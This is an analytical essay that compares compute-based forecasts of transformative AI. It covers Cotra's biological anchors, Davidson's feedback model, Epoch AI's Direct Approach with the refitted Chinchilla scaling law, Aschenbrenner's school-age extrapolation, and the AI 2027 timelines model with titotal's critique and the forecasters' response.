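Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022. She gave about five reasons, none of which was simply that algorithms were improving faster, and attributed most of the change to further thought and conversation rather than to events. The revision shows that a careful person could get quite different dates from the same framework, though it doesn't show that she had fitted the original model to a respectable date, as some critics suspected.

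In 2023 Ajeya Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson published a model in which AI speeds up its own development. In Open Philanthropy's description of the model, developers reach artificial general intelligence by improving and scaling up existing methods, and better algorithms count as extra effective compute.

Davidson's default threshold for AI that can do all cognitive work was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. He guessed that AI able to do 20% of that work, measured by its economic value, would need 10,000 times less, or 10³² FLOP. Once AI passes the lower threshold, it takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms. That research then speeds up, which raises effective compute and allows AI to do more of the research.

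According to Alexander, this loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In early 2026 he thought the loop had barely begun to have an effect, so he doubted that it explained why AI had progressed faster than Cotra expected.

### Growth in effective compute

Alexander found a better explanation in John Crox's 2025 report card, which used measurements from Epoch AI to assess Davidson's model. Most of its criticisms also apply to Cotra's model. The table shows the growth rates Alexander took from the report card. The forecast for physical compute isn't in his text, but it follows from the other two forecasts.

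| Growth per year | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest training runs | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The forecast for effective compute and the measured growth in physical compute alone are both 3.6, which is a coincidence. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude.

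GPT-3, the largest language model when Cotra wrote, took a few times 10²³ FLOP to train. Her median for medium horizons was 3 × 10³⁴, about eleven orders of magnitude more. The time needed to cover that distance is:

at 3.6-fold growth: 11 / log(3.6) ≈ 20 years, or about 2040

at 10.7-fold growth: 11 / log(10.7) ≈ 11 years, or about 2031

The slower rate, 3.6-fold a year, still gives a date twelve years before Cotra's median, so she can't have expected it throughout. Her assumptions for the years after 2025 combine to give only about 2.5-fold growth a year. Crox's own text also gives the original rate in Davidson's model as about 2.5, and the measured rate as about 12. At 2.5-fold growth a year, eleven orders of magnitude take 28 years, which gives a date of 2048. Alexander's figures therefore probably understate how far the long-run forecast was from the measured trend.

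### Why image classifiers gave too low a figure

Cotra took a 16-month halving time from image classifiers, which is a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency each year. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had measured it against AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. Cotra also had some evidence from other fields. Software for a class of optimisation problems had halved its requirements every 13 months, and an older survey of six domains suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Her own assumption, a halving time of two to three years, is a gain of 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold a year.

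Her adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between 1.3 and the measured figure of 3.0, and the rest was already in the study.

The most likely reason is that matching AlexNet was an easy target. Epoch AI explains efficiency gains with a graph of capability against training compute, in which a better algorithm shifts the line to the left. If the new line is parallel to the old one, the reduction in compute is the same at every level of capability, so an easy test measures it as well as a hard one. If the new line is steeper, the reduction grows with the difficulty of the target. Hernandez and Brown kept the target at AlexNet's 2012 performance, while developers moved on to harder ones.

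Christiano's chess figures fit this pattern, as does the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with scale. A University of Chicago team writing for Epoch AI reviewed earlier research, ran some small tests, and found that the biggest algorithmic advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A researcher who tests methods only on small, easy problems will tend to miss their value.

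As Cotra had expected, researchers couldn't directly measure their progress on a transformative model. But pretraining loss was a good substitute for developers of language models, because they could try to lower it and models with lower loss tended to be better at many things.

Several later estimates put algorithmic progress at about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three of them. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, guessed fourfold. A study of open models by Gundlach and colleagues found threefold, based on the falling price of AI after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

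MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a different method and gets a much higher estimate. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes improvements made after pretraining. It fits a line through the models that had reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. On this measure, the compute needed to catch up with an existing model fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. One critic replied that the result depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used unusually large amounts of compute for their capability, so later models could beat them with less compute even without much progress at the frontier.

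### What the corrected date tests

Alexander writes that when Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, the model predicted human-level AI in 2030, which "matches the current vibes". He counts this in favour of Cotra's general approach, because correcting two growth rates would have made her forecast look prescient.

Crox's new growth rates alone moved the forecast date for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. To get to 2030, he also lowered the threshold from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research, a share he admitted was hard to base on evidence. The 2030 date therefore depends partly on a new guess about the quantity the anchors were meant to estimate.

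If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's level, it reaches Cotra's short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP in about 2027 and her long-horizon median of 10³⁸ FLOP in about 2034. Growth this fast puts both dates close to 2030 even though the thresholds differ by a factor of ten million, so a plausible date is little evidence for which threshold is right.

The "current vibes" are not an independent check either. Human-level AI had not arrived when Alexander wrote, so he was comparing one forecast with others, many of which also extrapolate from compute.

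The lifetime anchor has been tested more directly. GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, more than Cotra's unadjusted figure of 10²⁴, and did not transform the economy. Her adjusted median was 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, equivalent to about 10²⁹ with 2020 algorithms, because algorithms became three times as efficient each year for five years. So training runs have probably passed the adjusted anchor too, yet the world economy is not doubling every two and a half years. This is evidence against the lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave only 5% weight, but hardly any evidence against the larger anchors.

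Even this test depends on how one measures algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency had improved at MIRI's catch-up rate since 2020, effective compute would have passed the medium-horizon median by 2026.

Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky's reasons have held up less well so far, since progress came mainly from scaling up and refining existing methods. Alexander treats the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 as a modest change in the trend. That may understate their effect, because the best models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index then began to rise about twice as fast, without a matching change in the growth of training compute. Cotra's model did not allow for that kind of gain.

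### Two kinds of horizon

Alexander also tries to test the anchors with data from METR, a research organisation that measures AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In February 2026 the best models had time horizons of hours, close to a full day. Alexander concludes that this rules out Cotra's "seconds" anchor, because AI can already do much longer tasks and still isn't human-level.

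But Cotra's horizon length is a different quantity because it concerns feedback during training. A model can learn from feedback every second and then work on a task for hours, as OpenAI's Dota program won games far longer than its training horizon.

METR's results may even favour the short-horizon anchor. Language models get most of their basic training from predicting the next token, which gives immediate feedback, and they can now do work that takes a person hours. Developers also train them on longer tasks afterwards, so the results don't show that immediate feedback is enough. But the results can't rule out an anchor of 10³¹ FLOP, because the largest known training run had not yet reached that level, assuming threefold algorithmic progress a year.

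## The Direct Approach: from prediction error to text that passes as human

Barnett and Besiroglu of Epoch AI, in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), used scaling laws, without any comparison to the brain, to estimate a compute threshold. They estimated how much compute it would take to train a language model whose writing a skilled reader can't tell from an expert's.

Matthew Barnett named this the Direct Approach in his post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, which also describes how he arrived at the idea. In 2021 he had extrapolated the trend in language models' prediction error to what he thought was human level. He later noticed that he had picked the error that no model can get below, which a scaling law reaches only with infinite compute. Human-level error had to be slightly higher, and he needed a principled way to decide how much higher.

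### How loss measures detectability

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. No model can have a loss lower than the entropy of the text. The amount by which a model's loss exceeds that entropy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

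The same quantity sets how fast a judge can tell the two apart. Imagine an ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities and reads a text one token at a time. If people would write the next token with probability 0.3 and the model would write it with probability 0.2, seeing that token raises the odds of a human author by a factor of 1.5. The judge multiplies these factors together or, equivalently, adds up their logarithms. When the text is human, the average logarithm per token is exactly the KL divergence. Starting from even odds, the judge therefore needs about:

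tokens = ln(odds required) / (loss − entropy)

For odds of 100 to 1, the numerator is ln(100), or about 4.6 nats.

Successive tokens in real text depend on one another. To apply the formula anyway, Barnett and Besiroglu assume that the statistics of language stay constant and that one long sample is representative of language as a whole. They acknowledge that this is an approximation.

Human readers aren't ideal judges, so Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person draws the same conclusions from each token as an ideal judge but moves towards them more slowly, by a constant "slowdown" factor. A judge with a slowdown of 50 needs 50 times as many tokens. On average, the result is the same as if the judge noticed only one-fiftieth of the evidence. The calculation doesn't include people's skill at predicting the next token, and a commenter on Barnett's post pointed out that language models are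 already much better at that than people are.

Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance as the number of tokens a given judge needs to tell its text from human text. They illustrate it with a chess program that a grandmaster can tell from another grandmaster only after 250 moves. Most games end sooner, so the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster. More generally, they assume that if nobody can tell a model from the people it imitates over the length of a task, it must be at least as competent as they are.

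Successful imitation of humans is sufficient for competence but not necessary. A program can play superb Go, for example, in a style no person would use. Developers may therefore find a route to competence that takes less compute than imitation, which is why Barnett and Besiroglu describe their result as a "soft" upper bound on the compute required.

### A worked example

The Direct Approach takes its scaling law from the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues. They fitted an equation for the loss L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

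L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the floor, which Hoffmann and colleagues interpret as the entropy of natural text. The other two terms are the losses from too few parameters and too little data. With the constants printed in their paper, the equation becomes:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Training a model with 10¹² parameters on 2 × 10¹³ tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a quarter of the estimate for Grok 4. The token count is close to the 21.2 trillion that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend for a model of that size. The parameter term is 0.034 nats and the data term is 0.077, so the loss is 0.111 nats above the floor. An ideal judge would need about 41 tokens (4.6 / 0.111), or one to two sentences, to reach odds of 100 to 1.

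The constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original training runs from a published chart, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. They fitted the same equation and got:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The difference arose mainly because the software searching for the original constants stopped too early, as members of the original team confirmed. Rounding the constants for publication made the fit worse still. At Chinchilla's scale, the old equation put the optimum at about 70 training tokens per parameter. The new one puts it at about 20, which is a good reason to prefer it, since Chinchilla itself used 20 and the team's other methods agreed with that figure.

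With the new constants, the same trillion-parameter model is only 0.061 nats above the floor, and the ideal judge needs 76 tokens. The correction looks modest at this length but grows for longer texts.

To pass as human for 10,000 tokens, a model's loss must be within 4.6 / 10,000 = 0.00046 nats of the floor. Of the many combinations of N and D that achieve this, the one that needs the least training compute, usually estimated as 6 × N × D, has 3 × 10¹⁸ parameters and 1.5 × 10²² tokens under the original equation. Under the refitted equation, it has 1.4 × 10¹⁸ parameters and 1.1 × 10¹⁹ tokens. The last row of the table gives the same calculation for a human judge with a slowdown of 53, the median guess at Epoch AI.

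| | Original constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter model: nats above the floor | 0.111 | 0.061 |
| Tokens an ideal judge needs | 41 | 76 |
| FLOP to pass for 10,000 tokens, ideal judge | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 9 × 10³⁷ |
| FLOP to pass for 10,000 tokens, human judge | 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁸ |

The refit lowers the compute required by a factor of about 3,000 for the ideal judge and nearly 90 for the human judge. For the ideal judge, rounding accounts for only a factor of two. The rest comes from small changes in the exponents, which matter more the further one extrapolates.

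The four compute figures run from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, a range roughly as wide as the gap between the medians of Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors. The range is this wide because compute rises steeply with the length of the text. Making a model pass as human over a text ten times as long takes about three million times the compute under the original equation, and 400,000 times under the refitted one. A tenfold error in the slowdown changes the estimate by the same factors.

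### The published estimates

No one had measured the slowdown or the required length, so Epoch AI polled its own staff. Its forecast using the method gives the slowdown a median of 53.1, with a 70% chance of being between about 10 and 290. The required length has an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. Epoch AI based this range on the length of scientific papers, which average about 5,600 tokens, because it thought AI that could produce convincing research would probably be transformative.

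These ranges look reasonable for quantities nobody has measured, but they become much wider when converted to compute, which depends steeply on length. Under the original equation, the range for length alone corresponds to 13 orders of magnitude of compute. If the two guesses are independent, their combined 80% range is about 18 orders of magnitude. Barnett had criticised Cotra's estimate as uninformative because it covered more than 20 orders of magnitude.

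Barnett's personal estimates were much narrower. In his post he put the requirement at 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms and considered 10⁴⁰ a reasonable hard upper bound. He based these figures partly on how long a text he thought Chinchilla could write coherently. Someone who thinks it could manage a tweet but not a short blog post would choose a slowdown between 10 and 50, then follow the corresponding line on a chart up to the length of a scientific paper. This is a sensible way to fill in an unknown number, but the slowdown then depends on the forecaster's impression of how capable an existing model is, as well as on how well people detect AI text. Cotra had avoided extrapolating from such impressions because people disagree about them.

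In May 2023, Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gave Barnett's bound as roughly 10³⁵ FLOP. This includes two orders of magnitude that he suggested adding to allow for scientific text being harder to learn than the web pages in the original experiments. Under the original equation, doubling the length of the text would raise the bound by about as much. His central estimate was 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms.

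To forecast when transformative AI might arrive, Epoch AI first lowered the probability of low compute requirements, since training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP hadn't produced it. Then, to get a central estimate instead of an upper bound, it moved every requirement closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, keeping five-sevenths of the distance in orders of magnitude, so 10³² FLOP became 10³⁰. Epoch AI chose this fraction by judging how much less compute other methods might need.

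Combined with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms, this gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and an 85% chance by 2050, with a median of 2029. Epoch AI said the output did not represent its authors' overall view. In May 2023, Barnett's own median was 2045, allowing for regulation and other delays.

### Extrapolating to the floor

The training runs behind the Chinchilla equation used models of up to about 16 billion parameters and at most 500 billion tokens. A model that fools an ideal judge for 10,000 tokens would be about 100 million times larger. Even the case in the table that needs the least compute, with refitted constants and a human judge, requires 15 trillion parameters and about 200 trillion tokens, six times the size of Qwen3's training set.

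*Skaling* (2026) tests how well such equations predict runs outside the range used to fit them. The Chinchilla equation fits one large set of runs closely, explaining 99.5% of the variation. But in four tests, its errors were three to seven times as large on the most distant runs as on runs within the fitted range. On the same large set, the paper's own equation was about twice as accurate as Chinchilla's within the fitted range, but only slightly more accurate at the far end. A close fit is therefore poor evidence that a curve will hold over many more orders of magnitude.

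Uncertainty about the floor, E, is a bigger problem. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate E with a standard error of 0.03 nats, and their value differs from the original estimate by 0.12 nats, more than the gap left by the trillion-parameter model. To pass as human for 10,000 tokens with an ideal judge, a model needs a gap of 0.00046 nats, about 1/65 of that standard error. With the human judge, the gap can be 0.024 nats, still smaller than the standard error.

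The fitted floor may not be the entropy of text. One commenter on Barnett's post argued that it is just the lowest loss that a particular design could approach with a particular training method and dataset. Barnett replied that a flexible enough model should converge on the true entropy, but conceded that existing ones probably wouldn't, partly because they can only take in a limited amount of preceding text. If a design's floor is 0.03 nats above the true entropy, an ideal judge will identify its text as machine-written after about 150 tokens, however much compute the developer uses.

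### When imitation falls short of the work

Averaging over tokens can hide the errors that matter most. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), published on the forecaster Nuño Sempere's website, gives the example of a model that is nearly always convincing but occasionally makes an obvious error, like the malformed hands in AI-generated pictures. Suppose a model imitates people perfectly except for one mistake every 5,000 tokens that no person would make. Its loss on human text rises by only about 0.0002 nats, so the formula predicts that a judge will need 23,000 tokens to identify it. But the judge can identify it from the first mistake, which appears after 5,000 tokens on average.

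The formula fails here because loss measures how fast the judge gathers evidence while reading human text. Barnett and Besiroglu derive a separate rate for a judge reading the model's text, but that rate can't be calculated from a scaling law for loss. The two rates are close when the model is slightly wrong everywhere, but they can differ greatly when it makes occasional large errors, which matter in research or programming because a single bad step can ruin the result.

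The slowdown factor has a similar weakness. The reviewer objected that judges who knew they were updating too slowly could correct for it, and suspected that people instead mistake some signs of a machine for signs of a person. If so, no constant factor describes how they update, and reading more text might not lead them to the right answer.

It also matters which text the model is imitating. The Chinchilla equation describes average loss on a mixture dominated by web text. A developer could lower that average by adding data unrelated to science, without making the model any better at research. Even a model trained only on scientific papers might learn to write convincing papers with invented results, because the text need not reveal that nobody ran the experiment.

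Barnett treats a good scientific paper as the product of a process that includes forming hypotheses and collecting data, so a model that reliably wrote genuine papers would have to master that process. Commenters replied that science also requires observing the world, and that an important new paper goes beyond the existing literature. Barnett accepted the first point and said his real target was the ability to think reliably over long stretches of text. He answered the second by noting that models already wrote novel poems. This is some evidence that they can go beyond their training data, but little evidence that they can make discoveries.

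### Length and difficulty

Barnett chose the length of a paper because he thought the hardest reasoning in research spans roughly that length. But length and difficulty don't always go together. A commenter gave the example of equations that describe nature, which may be only a few symbols long but require keeping many things in mind to find. The published text also omits the notes, failed attempts and conversations behind it. If these count, the relevant length is much greater than 5,600 tokens. On the other hand, a long technical manual may contain little difficult reasoning, and someone could do useful research one short step at a time.

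The choice of text length is unusually important because the relation is so steep. Using a book of 100,000 tokens instead of an average paper raises the requirement by about eight orders of magnitude under the original equation, and by about seven under the refitted one. The scaling law gives no reason to prefer either length. In this respect, the required length has the same role in the Direct Approach as horizon length has in Biological Anchors.

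Barnett and Besiroglu said this part could be tested on simpler tasks. They suggested calculating the compute needed to imitate good play at noughts and crosses, chess and Go, then comparing it with the compute developers had needed to build strong programs. To measure the slowdown, they proposed showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them to decide quickly and accurately whether a person wrote it. Barnett counted testability and fewer free parameters among the approach's main advantages over biological anchors. He still thought the most likely outcome was that the approach would be useless for forecasting.

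### The approach in 2025 and 2026

Developers now train language models well beyond imitation, for instance by rewarding them for correct answers. The upper bound can still hold, because a model that learns from rewards can become competent with less compute than a perfect imitator would need, but the bound becomes less informative. Such training also weakens the connection between loss and detectability, since a model may write less like a person as it gets better at its tasks.

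Epoch AI's log of changes to its forecast ends in March 2024, when it switched off the interactive version. The refit came out that spring, and the published forecast still uses the old constants. (It also prints A as 306 instead of 406, which changes the compute by only about a factor of two.)

Later training runs allow a rough check. According to the refitted equation, a model needs about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms to pass as human for the length of an average paper, given odds of 100 to 1 and a slowdown of 53. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to more than 10²⁸ FLOP with those algorithms. By these figures, developers already had more than enough compute for such a model, yet the economy had not been transformed. Either such a model would not have been transformative, or at least one of the numbers is wrong. Epoch AI's forecast is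 still consistent with this result because its range for the required length extends to 222,000 tokens, but such a wide range also makes the forecast hard to refute.

Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates for artificial general intelligence in compute-based forecasts now fall in the 2030s. They also find that the field still lacks independent validation of its influential models, and that too few forecasts have resolved to judge anyone's accuracy.

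Other research has moved towards predicting performance without interpreting the loss. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that a simple power law relates training compute to accuracy on several popular benchmarks, provided the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. Their method, which they also call direct, predicts benchmark scores directly from compute and doesn't involve judges or human-like text. Barnett had anticipated that forecasters might need benchmark results instead of loss. Such results are easier to check than a hypothetical judge's verdict.

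## Counting orders of magnitude: from school ages to superintelligence

Benchmark scores rise fairly predictably with compute, but a forecaster still has to decide which score would amount to human-level AI. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner instead compared three OpenAI models to children at different stages of school, and projected that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher. He called this "strikingly plausible" and said it required only a belief in "straight lines on a graph".

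### From preschooler to high-school student

| Model | School age | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Preschooler | 4 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Elementary-school pupil | 3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Bright high-school student | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ |

Epoch AI's figures imply that compute grew by about 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner added one to two more for better algorithms, which makes 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute in four years.

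He set the ages by recalling what impressed people about each model at its release. GPT-2 could write a half-coherent story about unicorns but could barely count to five. GPT-3 could do basic arithmetic and write simple marketing copy. GPT-4 outscored most high-school students on the SAT and other exams, and is the only one of the three that he compared with real students' results.

An outsider can check the compute estimates against public information about chips and training runs, and even for GPT-4 the range is only fivefold. The school ages are impressions rather than measurements. Another judge could have put GPT-4 much lower, since by Aschenbrenner's account it could think usefully for only the equivalent of a few minutes, while a high-school student can work on a project for weeks. He concedes that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed".

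### Another jump of the same size

For the four years after GPT-4, Aschenbrenner expected two to three orders of magnitude from compute and one to three from algorithms. That adds up to three to six, and his best guess was about five, or 100,000-fold. A gain of roughly that size had taken models from the level of a preschooler to that of a high-school student, so he expected another to produce models that could outperform PhDs and the best experts. The low end of his range is only half to two-thirds of the earlier gain in orders of magnitude, so the second jump could be much smaller even on his own figures.

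His projections for the horizontal axis have been fairly accurate so far. Grok 4 used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4 and came out 28 months later, so compute grew by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, compared with the 0.5 he assumed. Later estimates of threefold yearly progress in algorithms also match his assumption.

The inference to ability is weaker, because it depends on the steps between school ages being equal in some sense, and it isn't clear which. Aschenbrenner remarks that AI is growing up at about three times the pace of a child. Going from four to seventeen is thirteen years of growth, and another thirteen would make the model thirty. But people gain far less ability between seventeen and thirty than between four and seventeen, and few thirty-year-olds can do AI research.

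He also expected gains from "unhobbling", which he couldn't place on the compute axis. Unhobbling means getting more out of a trained model, such as by giving it tools, letting it reason step by step, or training it further on people's ratings of its answers. METR tested three versions of GPT-4 that came from the same original training run. On one set of tasks, the basic version succeeded 5% of the time, the released version 20%, and a version with better tools and more of this further training nearly 40%.

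Aschenbrenner thought one of the biggest such gains would come from letting models think for longer. GPT-4 could make good use of hundreds of tokens of reasoning, and millions would be four orders of magnitude more. A study of the board game Hex had found that 1.2 extra orders of magnitude of compute during play could replace one order of magnitude of training compute. He estimated that if language models followed a similar rule, four orders of magnitude more reasoning would be equivalent to about three more of training compute, very roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

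That was a good prediction, since reasoning models arrived three months later and progress sped up. But its success counts against the mapping from compute to school age, because much of the improvement came from something the horizontal axis doesn't measure.

One part of Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't depend on school ages. He argued that if nobody knows how much effective compute human-level AI needs, forecasters should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude rather than years. He expected developers to get through about ten orders of magnitude in the 2020s, partly through a one-time rise in spending on a single model from under a million dollars to $100 billion or more. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 20 orders of magnitude, covering five of them in four years would give a 25% chance of crossing it. A later decade at the old pace of Moore's law,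 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, would give only 5% to 7.5%. This is a sound reason to think a crossing is more likely in the late 2020s than in any later period of the same length. But the 25% depends on the assumed range of 20 orders of magnitude, and a range of 40 would halve it.

### Measuring ability and guessing the endpoint

Ten months later, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) replaced the school ages with a measurement. It described in detail how AI might become superintelligent in 2027, and was published with the models behind the scenario. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

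An early milestone in their reasoning is the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, 30 times as fast and much more cheaply. The AI Futures Project's supporting document, *Timelines Forecast*, predicts its arrival partly from METR's time horizons, which are measured mostly on software tasks. The forecasters required an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%, and by that standard the best horizon was 15 minutes in early 2025.

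Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic then had to decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years of human work, setting the figure high to allow for the limitations of METR's tests, and Jurkovic chose 1.5 months. Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, or just over six doublings. METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and at that pace the two thresholds are almost four years apart. Other people can repeat METR's measurement, unlike comparisons with school ages, but the horizon required for a superhuman coder was still a guess.

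### A curve on which the threshold hardly matters

The most detailed criticism came from the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. After working through the code, titotal found that one of the assumed growth curves made the threshold almost irrelevant.

The forecasters gave about 40% of their probability to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time needed for n doublings is:

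months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. By then the horizon is infinite, whatever its starting length. The table shows how long a 15-minute horizon takes to reach three thresholds, assuming 2,000 working hours a year and leaving out the model's other adjustments.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Steady doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
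|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 trillion years | 53 | 238 months | 45 months |

Moving from Jurkovic's threshold to Lifland's adds more than two years on the steady curve but eight months on the accelerating one. Raising the threshold further, to a trillion years, adds only another eight months on the accelerating curve. titotal credits a Reddit user with a similar test of the full simulation. In that test, the simulation started from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, with a median of 2035.

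The forecast date depends much more on the assumed 10% than on the least certain input, yet the forecasters gave little evidence for the 10% and no range of uncertainty. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data and found that they matched the past about equally well. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of only a few months. Eleven data points were too few to show which curve to use. Six defensible curves predicted that the superhuman coder would arrive anywhere from less than a year to ten years later, or never.

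The model had other faults. It allowed for AI speeding up AI research, and when titotal ran it backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was already 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up was 3% to 30%. The forecasters' preferred method appeared to extrapolate scores on a research benchmark called RE-Bench, but the code used dates they had chosen themselves.

The forecasters paid titotal $500 and accepted several of these points. They explain in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that the poor match with the past came largely from a bug. Fixing the mistakes titotal had identified moved Lifland's median for the superhuman coder by nine months. Those fixes, another critic's corrections and some improvements by the forecasters together moved it from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from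 about 55% to about 30%.

They kept the accelerating curve, and Lifland now thinks he should have given it more weight. He argues that an AI much more capable than people would beat them at tasks of every length, so its time horizon would be infinite, and doubling at a steady rate can never produce an infinite horizon. He also argues that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks requires few new skills, because both depend mainly on the ability to manage a very long project.

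These are reasons to expect acceleration at some point, but they don't show when it will start or how sharp it will be, and the date depends on both. The argument from infinite horizons also depends on how one grades the tasks. METR measures how often a model succeeds, not whether it beats a person. An AI could outperform everyone and still fail more often as tasks get longer, in which case its horizon would be finite. The forecasters acknowledged this in their original write-up.

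A disagreement about what such models are for lay behind the technical dispute. titotal objected to people basing life decisions on this one, and recommended plans that would hold up however AI turns out. The forecasters also favour robust plans, but they point out that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about the coming decade. They would rather combine intuition with a flawed model than use intuition alone. That is a fair reason to publish the model, but it isn't evidence for either threshold.

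### Scales with unequal steps

METR's time horizons are real measurements, but they don't measure ability the way degrees Celsius measure temperature. Going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. Nobody has found a measure of AI ability on which equal steps mean equal gains.

Exam results show the difficulty. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but not 50% better. Going from 80% to 90% might take a much larger gain in skill than going from 50% to 60%, or a smaller one, depending on the questions.

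Combining many tests doesn't solve the problem. Epoch AI's capability index converts benchmark scores into points with an S-shaped curve, on which a rise from 50% to 73% counts the same as a rise from 73% to 88%. The index shifts and stretches this curve to fit each benchmark. Other shapes could fit the scores about as well and would give different distances between models. The index's faster rise since 2024 may therefore be partly due to the tests, because many new reasoning benchmarks appeared at about the same time as reasoning models.

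Equal gains in time horizon are probably not equal gains in ability, even though horizons look easier to interpret because they are in minutes. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes at 50% success for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If minutes measured ability, the step between these two versions would be larger than all earlier progress in AI, which is hard to believe. Measured in doublings, the same step is 1.3, which looks ordinary. Each doubling corresponds to completing roughly another 6% of METR's tasks, so the same data fit a description of explosive progress in minutes and one of steady progress in test scores.

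Aschenbrenner's argument needs equal steps, because he infers the size of the next gain in ability from the size of the last one. The *AI 2027* method would not need them if someone knew the horizon at which a superhuman coder appears, since a trend reaches a given horizon on the same day however the scale is spaced. But that horizon is a guess, and the spacing also affects which curve looks natural to extend. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* says that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start". A trend that is straight when plotted in doublings curves steeply upwards when plotted in minutes, so extending a straight line on each scale would give very different dates.

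### Superintelligence without an example

Forecasters can study good human coders to set a threshold for human-level coding. They can't do the same for superintelligence, because no existing system far exceeds the best people at nearly everything, so there is none to test and no record of how much compute one took. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) requires superintelligence to be "much better than the best humans", but its forecasters have to decide for themselves how much better that is.

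Time horizons are little help, because they measure a task by how long people take to do it, and a task that no person could ever finish has no such length. If Lifland is right about infinite horizons, the scale also ends too early, because an AI that narrowly beat people at tasks of every length would have the same infinite horizon as one that beat them by an enormous margin.

Superhuman systems exist in narrow fields. Aschenbrenner cites AlphaGo, which learned from human games of Go and then surpassed people by playing millions of games against itself. But a game of Go has a clear winner, which makes superhuman play easy to recognise and to train for, so the compute AlphaGo needed is a poor guide to what it would take to surpass people at research, law and engineering at once.

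Aschenbrenner puts superintelligence at least five orders of magnitude of effective compute beyond human-level AI. He got this figure by estimating what automated researchers could achieve in a year. He supposed that by 2027 AI companies would have tens of millions of chips, which could generate about a trillion tokens an hour at 2024 prices. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that is the output of nearly 200 million people. Reserving half the chips for experiments leaves about 100 million automated researchers, compared with a few hundred human researchers at a leading company.

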